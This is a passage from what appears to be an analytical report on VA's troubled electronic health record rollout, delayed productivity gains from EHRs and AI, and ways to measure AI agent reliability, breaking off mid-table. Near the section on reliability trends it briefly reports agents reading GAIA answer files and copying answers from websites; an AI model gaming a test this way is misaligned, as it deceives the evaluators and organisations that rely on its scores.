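The hospital also lost much of the information about its own performance because of the launch. VA OIG's *Deficits with Metrics Following Implementation of the New Electronic Health Record* (2022) found that, a year later, only 13 of the 103 measures behind VA's main performance score were fully available for Spokane. Data on waiting times were mostly missing, as were 17 measures that the hospital needed for accreditation. Staff sometimes spent days assembling a single report by hand, and department heads sometimes had to base decisions on their best estimates. Cerner had failed to deliver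 some reports, and nobody had been able to test the new measures before the launch.

So nobody knows for certain whether the predicted 30% fall in productivity happened. Several of the staff whom GAO interviewed said their departments were handling 50% to 80% of their earlier volume, but those were impressions from a few selected people. The best figures concern appointments. VA OIG's *Scheduling Challenges Within the New Electronic Health Record May Affect Future Sites* (2024) compared the last two full quarters before each launch with April to September 2023:

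| Site | Launch | Appointments booked | Scheduling staff | Overtime hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbus, Ohio | August 2020 (scheduling only) | +39% | +55% | +117% |
| Spokane, Washington | October 2020 | +41% | +17% | +24% |
| Walla Walla, Washington | March 2022 | −8% | −9% | +52% |
| Roseburg, Oregon | June 2022 | −14% | +5% | −76% |
| White City, Oregon | June 2022 | +19% | +29% | +30% |

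The VA OIG concluded that bookings rose overall because hospitals added staff and overtime. The increases in Columbus and Spokane are also inflated because they are measured against the first months of the pandemic, when hospitals were cancelling routine visits. At the three sites that launched in 2022, total bookings fell by 4.6% while scheduling staff grew by 6.2%, so each scheduler booked about 10% fewer appointments. That is a real loss, but it is much smaller than 30% and applies to schedulers rather than doctors.

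The new system had advantages too. Schedulers told the inspectors that it made video appointments far easier to arrange and let them block out a doctor's calendar up to a year ahead. Clinicians could read notes from outside hospitals that used the same software.

### What the staff said

VA surveyed staff before the launches about whether they felt ready. Fewer than a quarter responded at each of the first three sites, and scores were low on training and on knowing how to work in the new system. Program officials told GAO that a low score would not stop a launch, because they were already arranging extra support. They did not repeat the survey before going live to see whether the support had helped.

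After the launches, staff rated how easy the system was to use on a standard scale where 68 out of 100 is average. The score was 32 at Walla Walla and between 23 and 25 at the other four sites. Only 12% to 22% of staff answered, and unhappy people are more likely to respond, so the true scores may be somewhat better, but they are very unlikely to be near average. In a separate survey in September 2021, which about 56% of Spokane's staff answered, 83% said the new system had worsened their morale. A year later, 72% still said so.

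In another survey, in September 2022, only 6% of VA users agreed that the system helped them deliver high-quality care, compared with 23% of users in the military, which uses the same commercial product. The product was unpopular in both places, but VA's version, training or rollout seems to have made it more so.

These surveys also showed a weakness in VA's testing. GAO had urged VA in early 2021 to fix every serious test failure before launching anywhere else, and VA had none unresolved when the system went live at the next four hospitals. But staff there disliked the software about as much as Spokane's staff did. VA had planned an independent assessment of how well the system worked in everyday use, but dropped it from the test plan after deciding it would duplicate other reviews.

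### The known harms and the pause

The new system had safety problems beyond the lost orders. From the Spokane launch to May 8, 2022, VA received 1,134 reports of safety events involving the system at three sites. It identified one catastrophic harm, a category that covers death and major permanent loss of function, and two major harms, one of which involved the unknown queue. A November 2021 briefing listed 1,225 completed reviews of reported events and more than 2,000 still to do, so the two counts must have covered different things and should not be added together.

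At least one death followed a failure much like that of the unknown queue. A patient in Columbus missed a mental health appointment, the software did not add the visit to the list that prompts schedulers to rebook, and nobody rebooked it. VA OIG concluded that this may have contributed to the patient's withdrawal from treatment, and then to a drug relapse and death. The software error is well established, but its role in the death is the inspectors' judgment, and they also criticized the mental health care the patient received. Schedulers described the same kind of fault elsewhere. When a doctor's calendar changed, the system was supposed to move the cancelled appointments to a queue for rebooking, but some never arrived and others disappeared from it.

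VA paused the rollout in 2021 to review the project, launched the system at four more hospitals between March and June 2022, and then delayed the next launches twice. In April 2023 it halted further launches because veterans and clinicians said the system was not meeting expectations. The one exception was a hospital near Chicago that VA runs jointly with the military, where the system went live in March 2024.

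Staff opinion improved a little during the pause. Legis1, which follows Congress, reports that 13% of users in a September 2024 VA survey said the system made them as efficient as possible, up from 4% two years earlier. But 58 of the 71 users GAO interviewed in 2023 and 2024 said the system had increased risks to patients.

### The restart

In December 2024 VA announced that it would resume deploying the system, beginning with four Michigan medical centers. Three months later it added nine sites for 2026. Government Executive (2025) reported that the Michigan hospitals would go live almost simultaneously and that members of the House doubted VA was ready. In a December 2025 letter published by Senator Murray's office (2025), senators objected that VA was speeding up the rollout before it had adequately addressed defects its auditors had found.

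VA kept to its rollout plan. According to GAO's November 2026 testimony, *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, the system went live at 13 sites in six months, after taking three and a half years to reach the first six. VA plans 26 more launches in 2027 and wants to reach a total of about 170 sites by 2031, which would require an average of about 31 launches a year from 2028.

The results so far are better than in 2020. VA officials told GAO that the four Michigan hospitals were generally meeting their performance targets, and the officials concluded that the hospitals could serve veterans about as well as before. Spokane could not produce most of its measurements a year after its launch. *Beyond Go-Live*, testimony from the Veterans of Foreign Wars, credits the progress in Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Indiana to preparation and direct contact with veterans. But the Michigan results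 are VA's own account of four hospitals, and VA had not finished surveying users there. A hospital can also meet its overall targets while losing some patients' orders.

VA has also made slow progress on GAO's recommendations. Harris told Congress that VA had not fully implemented 14 of the 18 in August 2026, and 11 were still outstanding in November. In 2023 GAO had asked VA to set user satisfaction targets and show improvement before launching the system anywhere else, to avoid deploying it "prematurely". By August 2026 VA was already launching the system but had not fully carried out that recommendation. It also lacked a complete schedule for the whole project.

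The cost has kept rising. In August 2026 VA raised the ceiling on Oracle's contract from $10 billion to $27 billion, which surprised many members of Congress (Will, 2026, *Inside the bipartisan backlash to the $27 billion VA-Oracle EHRM contract*). According to the contracting documents, the increase was due to unexpected complexity and customization at each site. *VA Said Electronic Health Record Modernization Would Cost $10 Billion*, from the military officers' association MOAA, compares the $10 billion with a new total of $48 billion, but the first figure covered only the contract and the second covers the whole program. VA has also estimated $56.5 billion, and auditors were still waiting for the records behind that estimate (Oliverio, 2026, *VA raised Oracle’s contract cap to $27B*).

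Some of the most recent criticism is harder to weigh. Graham (2026), in *VA physicians' and dentists' association urges pause in new health record system*, reports that the association wants VA to stop new launches until it has fixed the problems at existing sites and independent reviewers have checked patient safety there. This is a professional group's opinion about risk, and GAO's findings on the unfinished recommendations give it some support. Oliverio (2026), in *Safety warnings went unresolved during VA health record modernization, former employee claims*, reports that a former Oracle employee alleges the company laid her off for warning supervisors that poor training and unresolved clinical problems could endanger veterans. Her claim about training is consistent with the September 2022 survey, in which 87% of users said their initial training had not prepared them well. The survey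 does not show that training was still poor in 2026, or that Oracle laid her off for speaking up.

VA Secretary Doug Collins said in November 2026 that VA knew when it signed the original contract that the record system did not fully meet the federal law on making technology accessible to people with disabilities (Will, 2026, *VA secretary*). Many of the department's patients and some of its staff are disabled veterans.

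## Why the productivity gains came late

Spokane's leaders planned for their hospital to lose 30% of its productivity for a year or two. The national case for electronic records assumed a much smaller loss, followed by large savings. In 2005, RAND researchers Hillestad, Bigelow and colleagues estimated in *Can Electronic Medical Record Systems Transform Health Care?* that the records could eventually save the United States more than $81 billion a year, about 4% of its health care spending. Eight years later, other RAND researchers concluded that the savings had not arrived.

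### The $81 billion forecast

Hillestad and colleagues collected studies of what electronic records had done for particular hospitals and clinics, then scaled the results up to the whole country. They assumed that 90% of hospitals and doctors' offices would adopt the records within 15 years, and estimated that greater efficiency would by then save $77 billion a year. The largest savings came from shorter hospital stays ($35 billion) and nurses' time ($14 billion). Preventing injuries from drugs would save about $4.5 billion more, bringing the total to more than $81 billion. Installing and running the systems would cost a little under $8 billion a year.

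The projected savings were described as "potential" and depended on systems that could exchange records, on most providers adopting those systems and using them well, and on "appropriate changes in health care". Politicians paid more attention to the size of the savings than to these conditions. According to IEEE Spectrum, Michael Leavitt, then the US health secretary, saw the projected savings as "a key part of saving Medicare".

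In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of proposed laws for Congress, criticized RAND's forecast in *Evidence on the Costs and Benefits of Health Information Technology*. Its most serious objection was that RAND had used only studies that found benefits. When a study found that electronic records had no effect or made things worse, Hillestad and colleagues blamed poor implementation. They knew about Koppel's study of order-entry errors, for example, but assumed that a carefully redesigned process would avoid such errors.

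CBO also doubted the savings from shorter hospital stays. RAND had assumed that a stay 10% shorter would cost 10% less. But if a patient goes home sooner because the tests happen faster, the hospital still pays for the tests. Hospitals also shorten stays by moving patients to nursing facilities, which cost money too. Most American doctors and hospitals earned a fee for each service, so they would lose income if they used their new software to avoid unnecessary tests.

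RAND objected to the criticism. CBO replied in *The RAND health IT study redux* (2008) that it saw no reason to change its conclusions, because RAND had estimated what could happen and Congress needed to know what probably would. Five companies had paid for RAND's work, including Cerner, which later sold VA its record system. CBO said it objected to the analysis rather than the funding.

### Which assumptions failed

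In 2013 Kellermann and Jones, in *What It Will Take to Achieve the As-Yet-Unfulfilled Promises of Health Information*, went through the conditions one at a time:

| Condition for the savings | What Kellermann and Jones found in 2013 |
|---|---|
| Systems can exchange records | The leading products were not designed to, and hospitals had little incentive to buy ones that were |
| Most providers adopt them | 40% of doctors and 27% of hospitals had at least a basic system |
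| Providers use them well | Few products were easy for clinicians to use, and studies did not show the promised gains in safety and productivity |
| Health care changes to suit them | Most providers still earned a fee for each service, and many vendors built their products mainly for documentation and billing |

They blamed the design and use of the software rather than the forecast, and expected the benefits to follow once the conditions were met. Kellermann, the senior author, also says in RAND's *More Changes in Health Care Needed to Fulfill Promise of Health Information* (2013) that slow adoption and providers' failure to change their processes were delaying the gains.

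That may be true, but it makes the forecast almost impossible to refute. Any disappointing result can be blamed on somebody's failure to meet a condition, which is how the 2005 team had already explained the disappointing studies. A hospital deciding in 2009 whether to buy a system needed to know how likely it was to meet the conditions, and the forecast didn't help it estimate that.

Widespread adoption, one of the conditions, had happened by 2019, when about four-fifths of hospitals had at least a basic EHR. Yet IEEE Spectrum reports that no rigorous national study has found the tens of billions in savings that RAND expected, so slow adoption was probably not the main obstacle.

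The 2013 RAND statement also mentions that annual health spending had grown by $800 billion since the forecast. That increase is weak evidence against electronic records. On RAND's own schedule, the savings in 2013 should have been about $59 billion, or 2% of that year's spending. Higher prices, new treatments and an aging population could easily hide a saving of that size. Studies that compare individual hospitals and doctors are much more informative.

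### What happened to costs and doctors' time

*The Trillion Dollar Conundrum* (Dranove, Greenstein and colleagues, 2014) tracked costs at thousands of US hospitals from 1996 to 2009. On average, adopting electronic records was associated with a slight increase in costs. In places where information technology was already a large part of the local economy, hospitals' costs rose at first but were lower after three years. Elsewhere, costs were still higher after six years.

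The likely explanation is that hospitals in technology centers can hire people who know how to set up software and reorganize work around it, or learn from neighbors who have done so. Technology centers differ from other places in many ways, so this is not certain. Dranove and colleagues' data end in 2009, when adoption was still mostly voluntary. Federal subsidies then hurried the remaining hospitals into buying, including many with no such help nearby, which were less likely to benefit if the explanation is right.

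Other research on costs is mixed. *The Impact of Health Information Sharing on Hospital Costs* (2021) reports that most studies of health technology find generally positive effects, including lower costs, but it also cites one that found no effect on cost or quality.

The most useful way to study how a launch affects doctors' output is to follow the same doctors before and after it. *Electronic Medical Records and Physician Productivity* (Bhargava and Mishra, 2014) did this with 87 doctors in 12 clinics of one academic hospital over 39 months. It measured output in work relative value units, a standard measure that scores each medical service by its difficulty and the effort it takes, so a doctor who sees a few very sick patients can score as highly as one who sees many healthy ones.

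Bhargava and Mishra found that electronic records affected doctors' productivity differently while they were learning the system than after they were used to it, and that both effects varied between internal medicine, pediatrics and family practice. They suggest that the variation comes from the balance between reading and typing. Electronic records make it faster to look up a patient's history but often slower to write a new entry, so they help doctors more when patients have long histories than when most are new or healthy. A vendor's average figure for time saved could therefore be accurate and still mislead a particular clinic.

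IEEE Spectrum cites studies in which doctors spent between 3.5 and 6 hours a day filling in electronic records. In one, doctors in outpatient clinics spent only 27% of their working time face to face with patients. These figures do not show how much of the burden is new, because paper records took time too. The Veterans Health Administration, which runs VA's hospitals and adopted electronic records early, offers a better comparison. According to For The Record (2015), its doctors took longer to enter progress notes than they had on paper. But the organization spent less on storing and finding records, and patients got more preventive care because the software prompted doctors to offer it. A study of only the doctors or only the organization would have missed some of these effects.

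New demands also took up some of the time that electronic records could have saved. Once information was easy to collect, insurers, managers and government agencies asked for more of it, and patient notes are now twice as long as they were ten years ago. Much of the labor that the software was supposed to save moved to human scribes, who type during visits. US hospitals and practices employ more than 100,000 of them, about one for every ten doctors.

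### The productivity J-curve

Economists had seen late gains from new technology before, and in 2021 Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson described the pattern as a productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity falls after a new technology arrives and rises later. Part of the fall comes from how productivity is measured. When a hospital trains its nurses and redesigns its clinics, it counts the hours as a cost immediately, but it doesn't count the trained staff and better process as output. Productivity therefore looks worse than it is. Later, the trained staff produce more and the training costs have ended, so productivity looks better than it is.

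The early loss does harm despite the measurement problem. A clinic that sees a fifth fewer patients while its staff learn the system may be making a sensible investment, but the patients it can't see have to wait longer for care.

A hypothetical clinic launches a new system, and its output falls 20% for six months, then settles at 5% above the old level. The clinic loses 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 months' worth of output, then gains 0.05 months' worth each month. It needs 1.2 ÷ 0.05 = 24 months to make up the loss, so it breaks even 30 months after the launch.

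The answer depends heavily on the assumptions, so the table repeats the calculation for some other cases. The later gains are all hypothetical, but two of the cases use drops in output that people actually planned for. RAND assumed that a doctor's office would lose 15% of its output for three months, and Spokane planned for a 30% drop lasting one to two years.

| Case | Fall in output | How long it lasts | Later gain | Break-even after launch |
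|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's assumption for doctors' offices | 15% | 3 months | 5% | 1 year |
| The invented clinic | 20% | 6 months | 5% | 2.5 years |
| The same clinic with a smaller gain | 20% | 6 months | 2% | 5.5 years |
| Spokane's plan, shorter version | 30% | 12 months | 5% | 7 years |
| Spokane's plan, longer version | 30% | 24 months | 5% | 14 years |

Few organizations keep software unchanged for 14 years, so a hospital on Spokane's plan might never break even. This is a particular worry for AI agents because vendors often replace the underlying models. If the invented clinic had to relearn its system after two years and suffered the same fall again, the second fall would start before the clinic had recovered from the first. Replacing a model may not cause that much disruption, but staff who have learned which mistakes to look for in the old model will have to learn again for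 the new one.

The J-curve can also serve as an excuse, because a manager whose project is failing can always say that it is still at the bottom of the curve. In the first six months, the hypothetical clinic looks exactly like a clinic whose new system will never help. The difference shows only when output starts to recover, so it helps to write down in advance how large a fall is acceptable and when it should end.

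### Whether generative AI shortens the lag

Brynjolfsson and Wachter (2023), in *Will Generative Artificial Intelligence Deliver on Its Promise in Health Care?*, think the gains could come sooner this time. Brynjolfsson is one of the economists behind the J-curve, and Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, has criticized the way EHRs added to doctors' work, so both know the problem well. Their two main reasons are that generative AI improves quickly and that health care organizations are better prepared than they used to be to change their culture, staffing and workflow.

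The best evidence for this view comes from ambient scribes. *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) studied 1,868 doctors at a large academic health network that introduced a scribe made by the company Abridge. The network gave doctors access at different times and did not tell them the date in advance, so the study could compare doctors who had the scribe with those still waiting. This is weaker than a randomized trial, because the network may have had reasons for choosing who went first. But the two groups' output had followed similar trends beforehand, which makes the comparison more credible.

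More than half of the doctors used the scribe within a month of getting access. They spent less time writing notes, saw five or six more patients a month, and billed for about three more complex visits. Their output rose within the first few months and stayed up, with no sign of the initial fall expected in a J-curve.

The size of the gain is less clear. Aslim and colleagues report an increase of about 35 work relative value units a month, which they call 21% of the earlier average of 226.8. But 35 is about 15% of 226.8, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. The extra visits do not seem to account for 35 units either. By their figures, a long, complex office visit is worth 2.80 units and a short, simple one 1.30. Six extra visits would add 16.8 units if all were long, and turning three short visits into long ones would add another 4.5, for a total of about 21. The other 14 would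 have to come from somewhere else, perhaps from procedures or other services. The paper is a draft, so later versions may resolve this.

It is also unclear how much of the gain is extra care. A scribe records more of what happened in a visit, and a fuller note can justify a higher bill for the same visit. Aslim and colleagues argue that the higher bills reflect work that doctors did but had previously failed to charge for. Even if they are right, the patient gets nothing new and the insurer pays more. RAND had promised savings to the country, but much of what the scribe produced was income for the health network. Aslim and colleagues estimate that the gains would be worth between $1.6 million and $1 billion across all US doctors, a range too wide to be of much use.

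Doctors also trusted the scribe more as time went on. In 29% of sessions they kept the note it had written, leaving 83% of the text in those notes unchanged, and that share rose with experience. Aslim and colleagues suggest that doctors may have learned to speak in a way that suited the software. They may also have been reading less carefully, in which case some of the time saved came from skipping the check that catches scribes' errors.

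Most agents will probably bring productivity gains late, as EHRs did. AI scribes are an exception because clinics can use them without reorganizing their work. The doctor records the visit on a phone, then reads and signs the draft. But an agent that handles referrals takes over parts of several people's jobs, so the clinic has to decide who checks its work, who deals with the cases it cannot finish, and what happens when it fails. This kind of reorganization took a long time with EHRs. Scribes also had an unusually easy target, since much of the time they saved was time that EHRs had taken from doctors.

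Evidence from other industries fits the slower pattern better, although most of it predates generative AI. Zeng, Wang and Sun (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity*, cite a study of US census data in which firms' productivity fell by 2% after they adopted AI. They themselves studied more than 3,000 listed Chinese firms from 2016 to 2022. They scored each firm's AI capability using its annual reports, assets and job advertisements. They also scored the AI readiness of each firm's field from 0 to 1, based on how often patents in that field also involved AI.

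In an appendix, Zeng and colleagues compare firms that recruited AI staff in 2016 or 2017 with firms that did not. The later adopters gained significantly more from AI in fields that were ready for it, while for the early adopters readiness made almost no difference. They conclude that firms that adopt AI too soon miss the benefits, and they advise some firms to wait. Their coefficients complicate this conclusion. The table shows the approximate change in the next year's revenue per employee associated with one extra point of AI capability.

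| Readiness of the firm's field | Early adopters | Later adopters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (lowest) | −3.0% | −7.9% |
| 0.48 (average) | −2.4% | −2.8% |
| 1 (highest) | −1.7% | +2.7% |

In an average field the two groups did about equally badly, and in the least ready fields the later adopters did worse. Waiting helped only in fields where AI was already well established. Even that result is uncertain because Zeng and colleagues did not test whether the two groups differed. The gap in how much they benefited from readiness is only about 1.6 times its standard error, which chance could easily produce. The "later adopters" also include any firms that never hired AI staff. The study is therefore a modest reason to ask whether a technology suits the work before buying it, but it offers little evidence about whether hospitals should wait for better agents.

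### Cutting staff before the gains arrive

Late gains become dangerous when an organization budgets for them too early. Hillestad and colleagues stated that most savings would start only after a successful launch, once providers had changed their processes or reduced their resources. The $14 billion from nurses' time, for instance, is saved only if hospitals pay for fewer hours of nursing. A hospital that counts on that saving in its launch-year budget has to cut those hours when its staff are slowest and the new system is making the most mistakes.

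Suppose a clinic has 20 clerks who each process 100 referrals a month, just enough for the 2,000 that come in. When it starts using an agent, productivity follows the same J-curve as before, so each clerk processes 80 a month for six months and 105 after that.

If the clinic keeps all 20 clerks, it processes 1,600 of the 2,000 referrals it receives each month for the first six months, which leaves a backlog of 2,400. It then processes 2,100 a month and clears the backlog 30 months after the launch. If the manager instead counts on the 5% gain and cuts one job on the first day, the backlog reaches 2,880 after six months. The remaining 19 clerks can then process only 1,995 referrals a month, so the backlog never clears. To avoid any backlog, the clinic would need 25 clerks for the first six months.

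Spokane faced this problem when its regional office wanted to cut jobs just as the hospital was trying to hire. Some companies have reversed job cuts they made because of AI, but a hospital may struggle to do that because experienced staff take their knowledge of the old process with them when they leave.

The savings may also go to someone else. CBO distinguished between savings that a hospital keeps and those that go to insurers, patients or other providers. If an agent prevents a duplicate scan, the insurer saves the price and the hospital loses the fee. A hospital that cuts staff to match a forecast of total savings could find that its own work has not become cheaper.

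The agent is also less safe when staff are overworked. The clerks who process referrals are best placed to notice when one goes missing. If they are 2,880 referrals behind, the easiest job to drop is comparing the agent's reports with the specialists' queues every evening, because skipping it usually seems to do no harm.

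## How to measure whether an agent is reliable enough

Whether a clinic can safely skip its evening check depends on how often the agent fails and how often somebody notices the failures. The clinic may not have measured either rate. It usually has only the vendor's average success rate on a benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks.

### What an average success rate leaves out

If each run of an agent independently has a 90% chance of success, the chance that eight runs all succeed is 0.9⁸, or 0.43. Researchers call the chance that all *k* runs succeed pass^k. They also use pass@k, the chance that at least one of the *k* runs succeeds, which for this agent is almost 100% over eight runs. A sales demonstration is close to pass@k because the vendor can show a run that worked, but a clinic that sends the same kind of referral every day needs a high pass^k.

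The result depends heavily on the runs being independent. An agent that always fails on the same 10% of tasks has the same average, but it succeeds eight times out of eight on the other 90%. The best agent in Chen and colleagues' hospital simulations was closer to this pattern. It averaged 28.0% and succeeded three times out of three on 18.7% of tasks, whereas independent runs would have given about 2% (0.28³).

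The same arithmetic applies within a task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently, finishes a 50-step task without a mistake 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). Real agents often do better because their errors cluster in hard tasks and they fix some mistakes along the way. But to finish 99% of 50-step tasks without a mistake, an agent with independent errors could make only about one mistake per 5,000 steps.

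### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton looked at what engineers in aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing expect of a dependable system. They found the same four properties in each field and turned them into twelve measures for AI agents.

| Dimension | Measure | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
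| | Types of action | Whether the runs use the same mix of actions |
| | Order of actions | Whether the runs take those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How much cost and time vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools time out or return errors |
| | Environment | Accuracy when field names or date formats change |
| | Prompt | Accuracy when the user words the request differently |
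| Predictability | Calibration | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether the agent is more confident on tasks it gets right |
| | Brier score | How far its confidence was from the result, task by task |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which it broke no rule |
| | Harm severity | How serious the broken rules were |

Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 questions from GAIA, a test for general AI assistants that requires web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The other benchmark, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in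 the other 24. Each agent did every task five times. They also reworded the tasks, made tools fail and changed the format of the data. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the transcripts for broken rules.

**Consistency.** An agent's outcome consistency is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds on a given task.

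With five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. GPT-5.5 scored 0.60 on GAIA, so it must have succeeded on some runs and failed on others for between 42% and 63% of the questions.

An earlier version of the formula for outcome consistency gave zero to every task with mixed results, and readers of the draft spotted the mistake. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's article for general readers, *New Paper*, still gives scores of 0.30 to 0.75, which are too low. The corrected scores in Princeton's online *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* run from 0.55 to 0.87. These may be slightly too high, because an agent that succeeded at random half the time would score 0.2 on average with five runs, although the scale is supposed to put it at zero.

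Consistency is also no use without accuracy, because an agent can fail consistently. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the least accurate agent answered 12.9% of the questions correctly but tied for the highest outcome consistency, 0.84.

**Robustness.** Each robustness score is the agent's accuracy under the changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. Most agents scored close to 1 when tools failed, but the test was milder than its 20% failure rate suggests. In the researchers' published pseudocode, the test software retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery, so the agent has to deal with an error in only about 2% of calls.

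The agents handled rewording less well. The reworded tasks contained the same information but imitated real users' writing, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept only 86% of its accuracy on the GAIA benchmark. Doctors' referral notes are full of abbreviations and fragments, so a clinic should test an agent on real notes rather than tidy examples.

**Predictability.** An organization that wants the agent to pass difficult cases to a person needs the agent to be less confident when it is wrong than when it is right, a property called discrimination. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which tasks it got wrong. Researchers measure discrimination by pairing a success with a failure and counting how often the agent was more confident about the success. Guessing would score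 0.5. On τ-bench, Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives GPT-5.5 a score of 0.72, while Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the newest models in the study, scored 0.52. At that score, a clinic that sent Gemini's least confident cases to a nurse would catch few more errors than if it chose cases at random.

**Safety.** The safety score combines how often an agent broke a rule with how serious the violations were:

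$$S = 1 - (1 - S_{\text{comp}})(1 - S_{\text{harm}})$$

A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of τ-bench cases, with an average severity of 0.6, slightly worse than medium. Its safety score is therefore 1 − 0.064 × 0.6 = 0.96, which looks excellent even though the agent broke a rule in about one case in 16. The most common violations across all the models were wrong charges and refunds. The researchers sensibly advise treating safety as a hard limit, but a hospital should set separate limits for the violation rate and the average severity. The AI judge is another weakness, since Advani found that such judges were poor at telling whether an agent had finished its job.

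### Is reliability improving?

The overall reliability score is the average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores. Rabanser and colleagues found that it rose only slightly over two years, while accuracy rose a great deal. The table compares older and newer models, using figures from Princeton's *Provider* page for Google and its pages for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Unreliability is one minus the reliability score.

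| Models | Benchmark | Accuracy | Reliability | Fall in failure rate | Fall in unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro | GAIA | 52.5% to 76.2% | 0.78 to 0.82 | 50% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | GAIA | 46.7% to 79.2% | 0.74 to 0.84 | 61% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro | τ-bench | 71.8% to 82.1% | 0.81 to 0.86 | 37% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | τ-bench | 59.0% to 80.8% | 0.72 to 0.86 | 53% | 50% |
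| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 60.3% to 79.5% | 0.81 to 0.89 | 48% | 42% |

Accuracy improved more than reliability in every pair, but the gap is much wider on GAIA than on τ-bench. In τ-bench, the agent does customer service with a limited set of actions and fixed rules, while in GAIA it works on the open web. A referral desk is probably more like τ-bench's airline tasks than GAIA, at least if the agent doesn't have to make phone calls.

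The finding also depends on how the researchers built the score. Across both benchmarks, the 15 agents' accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but their reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. An agent that fails nearly every task still gains points for failing consistently, so its score has less room to rise. Predictability has the opposite effect, because the overall score measures it only with the Brier score, which improves automatically as accuracy does. An agent that always reports its average accuracy as its confidence, and so never flags which tasks it is likely to fail, would go from 0.76 to 0.91 on this measure just by improving from 60% to 90% accuracy.

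The tracker does not include the newest models that organizations can buy. Its latest entries are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The team notes that it omits Claude Opus 4.8. It also omits all the strongest public models of December 2026, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Those models may have narrowed the gap, but a hospital considering one of them would have to run the tests itself.

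Reliability would matter less if agents almost never failed. Rabanser and colleagues say that agents working alone in high-stakes settings need between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach that level. They expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as going from 90% to 99%, so they don't trust a straight-line extension of the recent trend, which they concede would bring perfect reliability in about three years.

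While updating the tracker, the team also found that agents could access the GAIA answers. The correct answer was in a file that the agent could open, the names of some folders revealed which benchmark it was taking, and some agents went straight to websites that had copies of the answers. The team fixed all three problems. A hospital that tests an agent on old referrals should likewise make sure the agent can't look up how those referrals turned out.

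### Tests on real work

Some researchers test agents on jobs that people were paid to do. The *Remote Labor Index* page from the research group Epoch AI describes a benchmark of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis, which together took professionals more than 6,000 hours. Scale AI, which built the index with the Center for AI Safety, says the median project takes a professional about 11.5 hours and pays $200. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges compare the agent's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good.

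The best agent scored 2.5% on the *Remote Labor Index* when it came out in October 2025. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 464* that the best score had reached 16.1% by July 2026.

Progress this fast makes any fixed view of what agents can't do risky. But the index measures capability rather than reliability. The score doesn't show how bad the rejected work was, or whether the agent would succeed on the same project twice. Failures also do little harm, because a client who commissions an animation looks at it before using it and loses only some time and perhaps $200 if it is bad. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, add that the tasks in such benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean agents could take over a whole occupation.

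An organization therefore also needs to test agents on its own work. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* warns that agents' rankings can change with the sample of tasks, their difficulty and the judge, so the agent that leads on freelance projects may not be the best for a clinic's referrals.

Testing one agent at a time can also miss failures that appear only when agents work together. Rabanser and colleagues warn that when agents use each other's output, one agent may build on something another made up. They add that agents often share training data and so tend to fail in the same ways.

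Having one agent check another helps less if the two tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each agent misreads 2% of referrals, and an error gets through only if both misread the same referral. If their mistakes are independent, errors get through on 0.04% of referrals. If the second agent misreads half of the referrals that the first one misread, errors get through on 1%, 25 times as many. These rates are invented, so a hospital should test the whole arrangement it plans to use, including the checker.

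### Comparing the agent with the people it would replace

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a set period under set conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can yet apply this definition to agents in general, because people disagree about what counts as a failure, an agent may receive almost any request, and its surroundings keep changing. A single clinic can apply it more easily, because it can define a failure as a referral missing from the specialist's queue at the end of the day, and it knows what its referrals look like and which software it uses.

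The clinic then needs three numbers for the agent and the same three for its staff: the failure rate *f*, the share of failures that nobody catches in time *m*, and the average loss from a missed failure *L*. The expected loss per task is

$$f \times m \times L$$

The agent is good enough to replace the current process if its expected loss, plus the cost of checking its work and fixing the failures people catch, is lower than the same total for the staff.

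Suppose an agent handles 200 referrals a day and fails on 2% of them, or four a day. If the clinic's staff catch 75% of these failures, they miss one a day, or about 250 in a working year. These figures are all invented.

| | Agent | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals a day | 200 | 200 |
| Failure rate | 2% | 4% |
| Failures a day | 4 | 8 |
| Share missed | 25% | 10% |
| Missed failures a day | 1 | 0.8 |

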